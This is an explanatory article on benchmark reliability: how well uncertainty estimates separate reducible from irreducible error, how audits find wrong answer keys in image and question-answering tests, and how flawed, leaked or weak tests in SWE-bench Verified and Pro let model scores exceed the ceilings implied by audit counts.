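*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 19 methods on image classification. Twelve of them produce separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates from the formula above. On ImageNet, the two estimates ranked images similarly for all twelve methods, with rank correlations from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means the same ranking. Estimates that measured different things would often rank images differently.

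Some correlation is expected because images that people find ambiguous are also rarer in ImageNet's training data, so models know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between two estimates from different methods, one designed to detect unfamiliar images and one from an ordinary classifier. The two kinds of uncertainty can therefore be separated on this data, though the formula doesn't separate them. The estimates from nearly all methods also correlated only weakly with human disagreement, with rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.46.

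For language models, the results depend on whether a question has one right answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) explain why in *The Illusion of Certainty*. If only one answer is right and a model spreads its probability evenly over four, the right answer gets at most 25%, so any spread means the model is missing knowledge. If several answers are right, the same spread could be exactly correct. The paper proves that no calculation from the model's answer probabilities alone can distinguish these cases, because any set of probabilities could be perfect under one true distribution of answers and badly wrong under another.

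To test this, they needed questions with known answer distributions. They took two existing sets of questions with several right answers, MAQA and AmbigQA, and counted how often Wikipedia mentions each answer. For a question asking for one component of the fire triangle, for example, they found 31 mentions of heat, 32 of fuel and 25 of oxygen. They then measured how often each estimator identified which of two questions a model knew less about. Guessing would get this right half the time.

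| Estimator | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several right answers (AmbigQA) | Several right answers (MAQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of one model's answers | 73–91% | 57–67% | 52–59% |
| Disagreement among three models | 85–87% | 58–60% | 50–51% |

The ranges cover six versions of three small open models. On the most ambiguous questions, many estimators did worse than guessing. The experiment's weak point is that it treats answer frequencies on Wikipedia as the truth. "Oxygen" is a correct answer to the question about the fire triangle, but the experiment counts a model that always gives it as lacking knowledge, because its answers don't match those frequencies. Tomov and colleagues got similar frequencies from other text collections, which shows that the counts are stable but not that a good model should match them. The mathematical result doesn't depend on the counts.

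*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) makes a related criticism of methods that estimate a question's ambiguity from a model's answers, because the answers also vary when the model doesn't know the answer. Estimating ambiguity from the question's possible interpretations instead worked better and was more efficient. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) shows that adding a signal for ambiguity makes it easier to predict when a model will be wrong. Both results suggest that separating reducible from irreducible uncertainty requires information beyond the model's answers.

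The most direct tests use invented worlds where the true probabilities are known. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to generate short memos about paper submissions, company loans or an AI that may be leaking a secret, and calculates the exact probability of the outcome for each memo. In the leak scenario, the lowest possible error is 1.9% if the memo reveals the secret letter, 7.4% if it narrows the letter to a range of four, and 14.5% for a range of eight.

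Because Dai and colleagues knew the true lowest possible error, they could check methods that estimate it from the labels of similar items. On submissions and loans, these estimates were often too high even with 4,000 examples, especially when the true value was low. There are so many possible memos that an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it, and the resulting mistakes look like randomness in the task when they come from a shortage of data.

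They also measured the avoidable part of the log-loss directly. When they increased the number of past decisions on submissions given to GPT-5.6 Luna as examples from 0 to 50, this part rose from 0.199 to 0.411. For Jev, a model built to output probabilities for decisions, it fell from 0.248 to 0.203. The results varied a lot between runs, but they show that a model's avoidable error can grow with more data from the right source, so a failure to improve doesn't show that only irreducible error is left.

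### Testing a claimed floor with two answers per question

When every question has one settled answer, as on GPQA Diamond, there is no need to estimate how much of a model's uncertainty is reducible. A model that divides its probability between two options on such a question has only epistemic (reducible) uncertainty, unless the question is badly worded. When a question can have several answers, the amount of disagreement within an ensemble is not good evidence of how much of the error is irreducible.

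Two independent answers per test question are much more informative, and they work with any model that gives probabilities, even one that never trained on pairs. For yes-or-no questions, Johnson and colleagues write each answer as 1 for yes and 0 for no, subtract the model's probability of yes from both, and multiply the two results. The random parts of the two answers cancel out on average, so the average product over many questions is the average squared gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. This holds whether or not the model is calibrated. For the straight-line model of the seeds, the average is 0.142. For a model with the right probability at each temperature, it is zero, although that model is still wrong about 10% of the seeds.

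The test needs many questions to detect small gaps. If the model's probabilities are near 50%, the average is uncertain by about ±0.005 with 10,000 questions, so the test could miss a typical gap of up to 7 percentage points. With the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, it could miss a typical gap of up to 19 points.

If the average is close to zero on a large enough test, the model's probabilities are close to the true ones, and no other model with the same inputs could do much better. This is much stronger evidence for an error floor than the model's own probabilities. But like any estimate from repeated labels, it doesn't detect mistakes that the annotators share.

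## Checking the answer key on the questions models still miss

An expert who rechecks a question can often find a mistake that repeated labeling misses because every annotator made it. In an audit, reviewers collect the questions that strong models fail, work out the right answers, correct the key or drop questions where needed, and score the models again. If the review is sound, the remaining errors are the models' own mistakes.

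Reviewers save work by starting with the questions a model misses, because a strong model is marked wrong on most questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 30 keys in a test of 1,000 questions are wrong, and a model knows the true answer to 98% of the questions. It is marked wrong on nearly all of the 30 and makes about 19 real mistakes on the other 970. Wrong keys are 3% of the test but about 60% of the failures, so reviewers can find nearly all of them by checking about 50 questions.

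### Image tests

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in the test sets of ten widely used image, text and sound datasets. They compared each item's label with the probabilities from a model that hadn't trained on that item, and flagged the items where the model favoured another label. For each flagged item, five crowd workers then chose the original label, the model's label, both or neither. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five chose the original label. For the two largest datasets, the workers saw only a sample of the flagged items.

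The workers confirmed 51% of the flagged items on average. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in the ten datasets are wrong, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for a large collection of sketches. The workers confirmed 2,916 errors in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or about 6%.

Correcting these labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But on the images for which the workers had agreed on a new label, the order almost reversed. NASNet, a large model, came first on the old labels and 29th on the new ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. The large models had probably become better at reproducing the labellers' mistakes. These images are only 2.9% of the test, too few to affect the overall ranking much. If they were about 9% of the test, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected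 labels.

Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Are We Done with ImageNet?*, collected new ImageNet labels with a more careful procedure and found that recent models had improved much less than the original labels suggested. Vasudevan and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?*, reviewed every remaining mistake of a few top models on a version of ImageNet that accepts several labels per image. They judged nearly half of the supposed mistakes to be correct answers, but about 40% were obviously wrong.

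### Question-answering tests

MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Annotators checked 5,700 of them, 100 per subject, for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), consulting the original source where they could find it and recording the type of each error. *Are We Done with MMLU?* estimates that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. In virology, the annotators found errors in 57% of the questions they checked. They didn't choose questions by whether models had failed them, so the estimate includes wrong answer keys that models happen to match. Correcting the errors automatically proved difficult, even when the type of error was already known.

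Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used language models to find suspicious labels. They report label error rates of 6% to 21% in existing datasets, and models performed up to 15% better on the corrected labels. When a model was more than 95% confident in an answer that contradicted the label, the label was wrong in over two thirds of cases. Confident disagreement from a model is therefore a good reason to check a label but not to change it, since the model can be confidently wrong.

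Humanity's Last Exam included only questions that the leading models of the time had failed, and this filter raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and that models fail all of these and 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 submissions, the filter keeps all 50 with a wrong key and 190 of the others. About 21% of the remaining questions then have wrong keys, which human reviewers have to catch.

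In July 2025 Andrew White of FutureHouse, a research organisation, argued that about 30% of the test's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. A team at Alibaba then reviewed all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately, several models attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decisions. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and couldn't establish whether the question and answer were valid for the remaining 689. Some revisions corrected only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores.

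One of the corrected questions describes a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The original key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem, but the right answer is the midbrain. On the questions whose text or answer was corrected, seven models scored between 8% and 20% before the corrections and between 43% and 52% after. Their scores on the whole test rose about a quarter as much, which implies that these questions make up about a quarter of the test.

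### Failures that remain after cleaning

The audits so far mostly show that models are better than their scores suggest. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) also found the opposite problem. They suspected that developers were blaming label noise for every error on tests that looked solved, such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems on which the best models then scored about 95%.

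In "Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?", Vendrow et al. (2025) gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One removed problem describes ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty at the end. They call the revised sets "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible, and tested 24 models on them.

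| Test | Questions before cleaning | Questions after cleaning | Average errors per model before | Average errors per model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) | 300 | 273 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 300 | 274 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| HotPotQA (reading comprehension) | 250 | 164 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 195 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

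On SVAMP and HotPotQA, most of the errors came from the benchmark. On GSM8K, about half were the models' own, and on Winograd nearly all were. In one Winograd question, stirring coffee with a pen turns out to be a bad idea because "it got full of ink". "It" is the coffee, but most of the models chose the pen. Cleaning a benchmark can also change how models rank. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu, et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from last on GSM8K to second from the top after the revision.

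Vendrow and colleagues then checked whether some of the remaining failures followed a pattern. In one problem, 67 classrooms of 66 students need six-seat buses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get 737, then unnecessarily rounded up to 738. Vendrow and colleagues generated similar problems with prime-number answers, and the model made this mistake 20% of the time. Three other models, when asked which of two events happened second, almost always gave the first. They were wrong on over 85% of newly generated questions of this type. A bad label in the original benchmark can't explain failures that recur on new questions with known answers.

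The 24 models date from January 2025 or earlier, and Ansari and colleagues' audit of GPT-5.6-Sol suggests that newer models make fewer errors of their own. On GSM8K, some of the remaining disagreement between models and the answer key is about wording. In one problem, a carriage ride costs $15 for the first paid hour and "twice the cost" for each hour after that. The answer key gives $75 for three paid hours ($15 + $30 + $30). Most models tested in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, including all the leading reasoning models, double the price again for the third hour and get $105. But the best models of early 2026 still failed about half of the corrected questions in Humanity's Last Exam, so many errors on harder tests were still the models' own.

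### Finding bad questions from the answers of many models

Reviewers can decide where to look by comparing how weak and strong models do on each question. The better a model is overall, the more often it should match the key. A question that weak models pass and strong models miss is therefore suspect. These invented figures show what the pattern looks like on questions with four options:

| Share of models that match the key | Weak models | Average models | Strong models |
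|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question, correct key | 25% | 45% | 85% |
| Wrong key | 30% | 15% | 3% |
| Correct key, but one wrong option is very tempting | 25% | 15% | 10% |

Truong and colleagues turned this into a test. For every pair of questions on a benchmark, they used the answers of 40 to 91 models to estimate how strongly getting one right correlates with getting the other right. If a single ability determines the scores, none of these correlations should be negative. They averaged the correlations for each question, and experts examined the 50 questions with the lowest averages on each of nine benchmarks. On the worst benchmark, 42 of the 50 were flawed.

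On GSM8K, the expert found 16 invalid questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed. Truong and colleagues also counted grading faults, which the earlier audit had not done. In one problem, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". On a Thai exam, the software that read the scanned pages mistook the Thai numeral seven for the similar-looking three, so the right answer was no longer among the options.

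The method works better with a larger and more varied set of models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. It can mistakenly flag a sound question that tests a different skill from the rest of the benchmark, because models that are good at one skill may be bad at the other.

For *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel used the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions. Some of these were factual, and others asked which of several responses to a prompt was better. For each question, they fitted the curve

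P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

P is the probability that a model of ability θ matches the key, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The question's difficulty is b, and a sets the curve's steepness. The weakest models match the key with probability c and the strongest with probability d. Land and Bikel fitted each question once with d fixed at 1, so that the curve rises with ability, and once with d fixed at 0, so that it falls. If the falling curve fits the answers better, the question is suspect.

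This flagged 874 questions. GPT-5.4 read the arguments of models on both sides and judged 81% of the flagged questions to be mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding matters of opinion, 95% were mislabelled. Simply ranking questions by how often the ten strongest models missed them reached 91.5%, so most of the signal comes from how often the best models miss a question.

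The judge is also a strong model, so it may make the same mistakes as the other strong models. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models didn't change the ranking, but the remaining models could still have the same bias. Land and Bikel also reviewed the most suspicious questions by hand, except those from GPQA Diamond.

Some answer-key errors have passed from one benchmark to another. One problem asks how far a hawk's prey travels as it falls, and the correct answer is 209.1 metres. When the problem was converted to multiple choice for MMLU-Pro, the key became 198.7 metres. JudgeBench, a test for models that grade other models, then copied the wrong key.

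A statistical method needs models to give different answers, so it can't assess a question that all of them pass or all of them fail. All the language models in the study failed the same 27 questions, which Land and Bikel inspected separately. They judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be a matter of taste, so none of the 27 was just a very hard question. In one case, the answer key marked a one-sentence summary of a snail recipe as better than the full recipe.

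GPQA Diamond may be different. Land and Bikel included 165 of its questions, and the method flagged six. They treated all GPQA keys as correct, because checking them takes experts, and suggested that strong models had chosen a tempting wrong option. But a wrong key would produce the same pattern. One of the six asks for the "most common" sources of hard-to-spot errors in genomics, and the key lists two problems, while the strong models tend to list three. If all six keys were wrong, they could account for more than half of the seven to eleven questions that the leading models miss.

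Making the questions trivially easy is a way to check the key with fewer models. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) replaced the wrong options with city names, so that only the keyed answer was related to the question. If models still choose a city, the question or its key may be flawed, though the change itself can also cause the failure. The flagged questions overlapped with those in which MMLU's annotators had found errors.

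### Wrong keys that give points

Suppose a model scores 95% on a test of 1,000 questions. Reviewers check the 50 failures and find that in 30 cases the model was right and the key was wrong, so they raise the score to 98%. But they haven't checked the 950 passes, and on some of these the model may have given the same wrong answer as the key. If there are w such passes, the true score is (980 − w)/1,000. The 98% is too high unless w is zero, and if w is 30, the true score is the original 95%.

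If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, a model that knows 98% of the answers would match at most one or two of 30 wrong answers in the key. But LayoutLMv3, trained on labels with the same errors as the key, gave the old label nearly five times as often as the new one on the relabelled pages of RVL-CDIP. At that rate, 30 failures where the model was right and the key was wrong would imply about 145 passes where the model gave the key's wrong answer, and a true score of only 83.5%.

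Reviewers can estimate w by also checking a random sample of passes. If they check 190 of the 950 and find four undeserved ones, the best estimate of w is 20, and the score is 96%. Because four is a small count, w could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 50, which puts the true score between 93.0% and 97.4%. Even if they found none, w could still be as high as about 15.

Northcutt and colleagues checked ImageNet this way. Experts reviewed images that the method had flagged and randomly chosen images that it hadn't, about one of each from every category. They found a problem with the label in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the others. Since 89% of ImageNet's validation images weren't flagged, the 16% rate implies problems with about 14% of all validation images, in addition to the 6% already confirmed. More than half of the problems in the unflagged images were pictures that deserve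 two labels, rather than plain mistakes. Still, an audit of only the flagged images would have missed about 70% of the problems.

The bias from reviewing only the failures is smaller if reviewers drop flawed questions instead of changing the key. If a model passes 950 of 1,000 questions and reviewers drop 30 flawed failures, its score becomes 950/970, or 97.9%. If 60 of the passes were on equally flawed questions, dropping those too gives 890/910, or 97.8%. The difference is larger at lower scores. With 500 passes and 500 failures, dropping 100 flawed failures raises the score from 50% to 55.6%, but also dropping 50 flawed passes lowers it to 52.9%.

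Checking only one model's failures can also rank the wrong model first. Suppose models A and B both score 95% on 1,000 questions, and reviewers correct the 30 wrong keys that cost A points. B also gave the true answer on 25 of those questions, so A now leads by 98% to 97.5%. But the key is also wrong on five questions where A matched it and B gave the true answer. Correcting those puts B ahead by 98% to 97.5%. Vendrow and colleagues reduced this bias by inspecting every question that any model failed, so a wrong key went unchecked only if all the models matched it.

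### Reviewers who see the model's answer first

A reviewer who starts from the model's answer may accept it too easily, especially if it comes with a fluent argument. In the ImageNet study, the crowd workers spent about five seconds on each image and chose between the given label and the model's suggestion. The experts had the same choices but spent 67 seconds on each image and looked up unfamiliar categories. The workers changed the label to the model's suggestion on 24.7% of the flagged images, and the experts did so on 17.7% of the same images. The experts more often decided neither label was right. The workers' haste probably explains part of the difference.

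The results for Humanity's Last Exam may have a similar bias. Calculated from its published scores, GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 40% on the questions whose text and answer stayed the same and 52.5% on the corrected ones. All seven models did better on the corrected questions, by one to 19 points. The experts couldn't verify some of the unchanged questions, so wrong keys may still be lowering the scores on that group. But models proposed some of the corrections after reading earlier models' answers, which could have biased the new keys towards answers that models tend to give. Expert judges made the final decision, which limits this effect but doesn't rule it out.

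Such mistakes add to the undeserved passes. If five of the 30 excused answers in the 1,000-question example were really wrong and 20 other passes were undeserved, the true score would be 95.5%, which is closer to the original 95% than to the corrected 98%.

Reviewers can guard against this by writing down their own answer before they see the key or the model's answer. It also helps to mix failures with passes and hide which is which, so that a reviewer who expects faults in the key looks for them equally in both.

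## Audits of two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

A programming problem has many correct solutions, so coding benchmarks usually run a model's code against a set of tests instead of comparing it with an answer key. Like answer keys, the tests can be wrong. OpenAI and several outside groups have audited two widely used coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Models scored higher than seemed possible given the number of flawed tasks the audits found.

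### How SWE-bench grades a fix

Each SWE-bench task comes from the history of a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone reported a problem, called an issue, and someone else fixed it with a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The pull request also added tests. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. It then writes its own change to the code, called a patch, without seeing the tests.

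Each task has two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the fix, and they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A model solves the task only if its patch passes every test in both groups.

The author of the original fix wrote the tests to check that fix, so the tests may reject other good fixes. In one task, a user reports that a function in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, ignores one of its settings. The hidden test requires a warning that the setting is deprecated, in the exact words the developers chose while discussing the pull request, but the issue doesn't mention a warning.

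### The 2024 screening

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI tried to remove such tasks. It hired 93 developers to review 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and, separately, on how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 on either scale, or reported another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540, from which OpenAI chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

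GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the gain came partly from removing impossible tasks and not only from removing hard ones.

In June 2025 the research group Epoch AI judged that few flawed tasks were left in SWE-bench Verified. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five top submissions had solved, and considered 14 invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. The estimate rose to 10% when they assumed a similar rate among tasks that only one or two submissions had solved, and they settled on a range of 5% to 10%. They also warned of a high risk of contamination, because the projects and their fixes are public.

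### OpenAI's audit of the tasks that models still failed

Progress had slowed by early 2026. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified leaderboard* lists seven models from six companies between 80.0% and 80.9%, a difference of fewer than five tasks.

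OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on each task and selected the 138 tasks that it didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and a second team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) that made them "extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human".

- Narrow tests, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, require details of one particular solution. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the issue asks for diagrams to show the types that programmers have declared. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A patch that does the job without a function of that name fails before the tests can even run.
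- Wide tests, in 18.8%, check for things the issue never asked for. One task from sympy, a mathematics library, comes from a pull request that fixed three separate problems with the same function. The issue text covers one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem they were given and failed on the other two.
- Another 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI found a much higher share of flawed tasks (59.4%) than Epoch AI (35%), although Epoch AI's set should have been harder, since no top submission had solved any of its tasks. Brand and Denain also tried to be strict, and counted one task as invalid because the issue mentioned negative hours while the tests included negative minutes. The two teams must have had different ideas of what a reasonable developer could infer from an issue.

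### The ceiling and the scores above it

If no model can solve the 82 flawed tasks, the best possible score is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. OpenAI didn't state this ceiling, but it follows from OpenAI's numbers. The leading models scored less than three points below it, so flaws in the benchmark seemed to explain their plateau.

Scores soon passed 83.6%. Steel.dev lists Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, at 87.6%. That month Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, averaged over five trials. In June it reported 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5.

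Even a model that solved all 418 other tasks would need some of the flawed ones to get these scores:

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, on average | Fewest flawed tasks it can have solved, out of 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 438 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 443 | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 469.5 | about 52 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 477.5 | about 60 |

OpenAI's own audit included evidence against treating 83.6% as a limit. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. If these were among the 82 tasks that the 83.6% excludes, the ceiling was at least 449 out of 500, or 89.8%.

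### Remembered answers

OpenAI's explanation for those 31 tasks is contamination. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorised. All three had memorised at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one fix, including its line numbers, from little more than the task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. These results show contamination, but OpenAI didn't publish the number of tasks affected, so we can't tell from them how much of any score comes from memorisation.

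Anthropic tested for memorised answers differently, by having a Claude model compare every patch with the original fix and estimate the probability that the patch came from memory. The model had instructions to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic also checked separately for copied comments. It then dropped every task on which any attempt by any model looked memorised and recalculated the scores, using many thresholds. At its reference threshold, which removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The original lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.7 likewise reports that the new model's lead over Opus 4.6 held up without the flagged tasks.

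This is good evidence that memory doesn't explain most of the improvement between models, but much weaker evidence about how Mythos Preview passed the flawed tasks. The filter removed between 40 and 75 of the 500 tasks, and those could include most of the flawed tasks that the model solved. The filter is also designed to detect copied code, while a narrow test may depend on a single name. If the model remembered `get_annotation` and wrote its own function under that name, the filter could miss it. Anthropic acknowledges that its detectors are imperfect and that Mythos Preview's results are consistent with the model having memorised some of the harder flagged tasks.

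### Good guesses and overrated difficulty

A model can also pass a narrow test by guessing what the original developer did. If a test accepts only one of four equally sensible return values, a model that picks one of them at random passes a quarter of the time. The odds are better when the model can read the surrounding code and see how the project's developers usually name functions or word error messages.

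*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) measured how often models pass overly strict tests, which reject some reasonable fixes. Two language models were given the issue and the tests for each task and asked whether every reasonable fix would pass. Both answered no for 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On tasks that earlier human reviews had classified, the two models caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The top 30 public submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. Overly strict tests therefore lower scores a lot, but models still pass them fairly often.

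The pass rate could also mean that the judges were wrong about some tasks. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged requirements and then retested 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix itself. The looser tests accepted 61% of these patches. Loosening a test always lets more patches through, so they also loosened the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches for those tasks then passed. The 32-point difference (plausible range 14 to 50) suggests that many flagged tests reject correct fixes. However, the model that loosened the tests was also one of the judges, and a patch that passes a looser test may still be wrong. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat the resulting gain of 33 to 60 tasks per submission as an upper bound.

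OpenAI's reviewers may also have overrated the difficulty of some tasks. The audit covered tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently, so o3 may have solved some of them in at least one of its 64 runs, which would show that they weren't impossible. OpenAI didn't report how many of the 82 tasks o3 had solved at least once.

All three explanations probably account for some of the passes, but nobody has measured their shares. Running the same task many times would help identify guessing, because a model that guesses passes only some of the time. It would not distinguish a model that remembers the answer from one that works it out from the project's conventions, because both should pass nearly every time. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models for the unstated details with and without access to the project's code, and comparing models released at different times. A model that knows the details without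 seeing the code has probably memorised them.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the company Scale AI that was supposed to avoid these problems. *SWE-Bench Pro*, the paper that introduced it, describes 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases, 18 of them private code from startups. The other codebases have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which the team describes as legally restricting the use of the code to train commercial models. The team chose them to make it less likely that AI companies had trained on the code. A professional engineer reviewed every task, clarified its description and removed ambiguous tests. The fixes are also longer, averaging 107 lines across four files.

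When SWE-bench Pro came out, Scale AI reported that top models scored around 23% on its public tasks, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. In April 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* listed scores of 57.7% for GPT-5.4, 64.3% for Opus 4.7 and 77.8% for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the top score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

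OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter read the task descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents with access to each project's code investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) were broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They counted 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation of it.

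If models failed every broken task, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the first count and 65.9% by the second. Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. Contamination may explain part of the excess here too. When OpenAI questioned models earlier, it found some memorised SWE-bench Pro tasks, though they were rarer than on SWE-bench Verified and no model reproduced a complete fix. *How good is Mythos?*, an outside analysis, puts Mythos Preview about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro but adds that it can't rule out memorisation.

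### Tests that check too little

Some broken tasks raise scores, so treating them as impossible is a mistake. OpenAI's categories for SWE-bench Pro include low-coverage tests, which check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. The AI agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in this category, and the engineers put 9.4%. Excluding these tasks lowers the agents' count of broken tasks from 200 to about 170 and the engineers' count from 249 to about 180. The ceilings rise to 76.7% and 75.4%, which are much closer to each other but still below 80.3%.

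SWE-bench Verified's tests also accept some wrong patches. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a task about a curve-fitting function that has trouble with missing values. The test uses only data in which both coordinates are missing, and an incorrect patch passed it. The paper also cites earlier work in which wrong patches passed on 5.3% of the tasks. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which, on average, 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong.

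*SWE-ABS* (2026) found a higher rate by writing harder tests. It adds tests for parts of the code that the original tests don't reach, then invents plausible but wrong patches and writes tests that catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, about 20%. If all those rejections were right, a score of 80% would mean that only about 64% of the tasks were correctly fixed.

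Harder tests can also bring back the problem of unfair rejections. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the *SWE-ABS* team had to revise or remove new tests on 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests depended on how the original fix behaved. Some of the remaining rejections may therefore be unfair.

Tests can also go out of date. Scale AI removed some outdated tests from SWE-bench Pro, such as ones that required the year to be 2025, according to the notes on the *SWE-Bench Pro* code page. A correct patch that passed such a test in December 2025 could fail it in January.

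### Why a count of flawed tasks is not a ceiling

Suppose a share f of a benchmark's tasks is flawed, and a model passes a share g of the flawed tasks. If it solves all the others, its score is

(1 − f) + f × g.

Subtracting the percentage of flawed tasks from 100% assumes that g is zero. The value of g depends on what the model has memorized, how well it guesses and how many of the flaws make tasks easier. It can therefore differ between models and rise over time, even if the tasks don't change.

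Two more audits of SWE-bench Pro give similar totals to OpenAI's. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 258 of the 731 tasks for overly strict tests, but the study had no set of sound SWE-bench Pro tasks on which to measure false alarms. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to score the quality of each task's tests from 0 to 100 and kept the 461 tasks that reached 80. Its score covers both weak and overly strict tests, so the similar total doesn't mean the two audits found the same flaws.

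The last column of the table shows the lowest value of g consistent with Mythos 5's scores of 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro.

| Audit | Flawed tasks | Ceiling if g is zero | Lowest possible g for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified: Brand and Denain, upper estimate | 50 of 500 | 90.0% | 55% |
| Verified: OpenAI | 82 of 500 | 83.6% | 73% |
| Verified: Aggarwal and Hu | 117 of 500 | 76.6% | 81% |
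| Pro: OpenAI, AI agents and researcher | 200 of 731 | 72.6% | 28% |
| Pro: OpenAI, engineers | 249 of 731 | 65.9% | 42% |
| Pro: Aggarwal and Hu | 258 of 731 | 64.7% | 44% |
| Pro: *SWEPatchTest* | 270 of 731 | 63.1% | 47% |

Mythos 5 scored above every one of these ceilings, but the audits may still be right about the flaws. On RVL-CDIP, the scanned-document test, models also scored above the level that perfect answers would reach, because they had learned the wrong labels.

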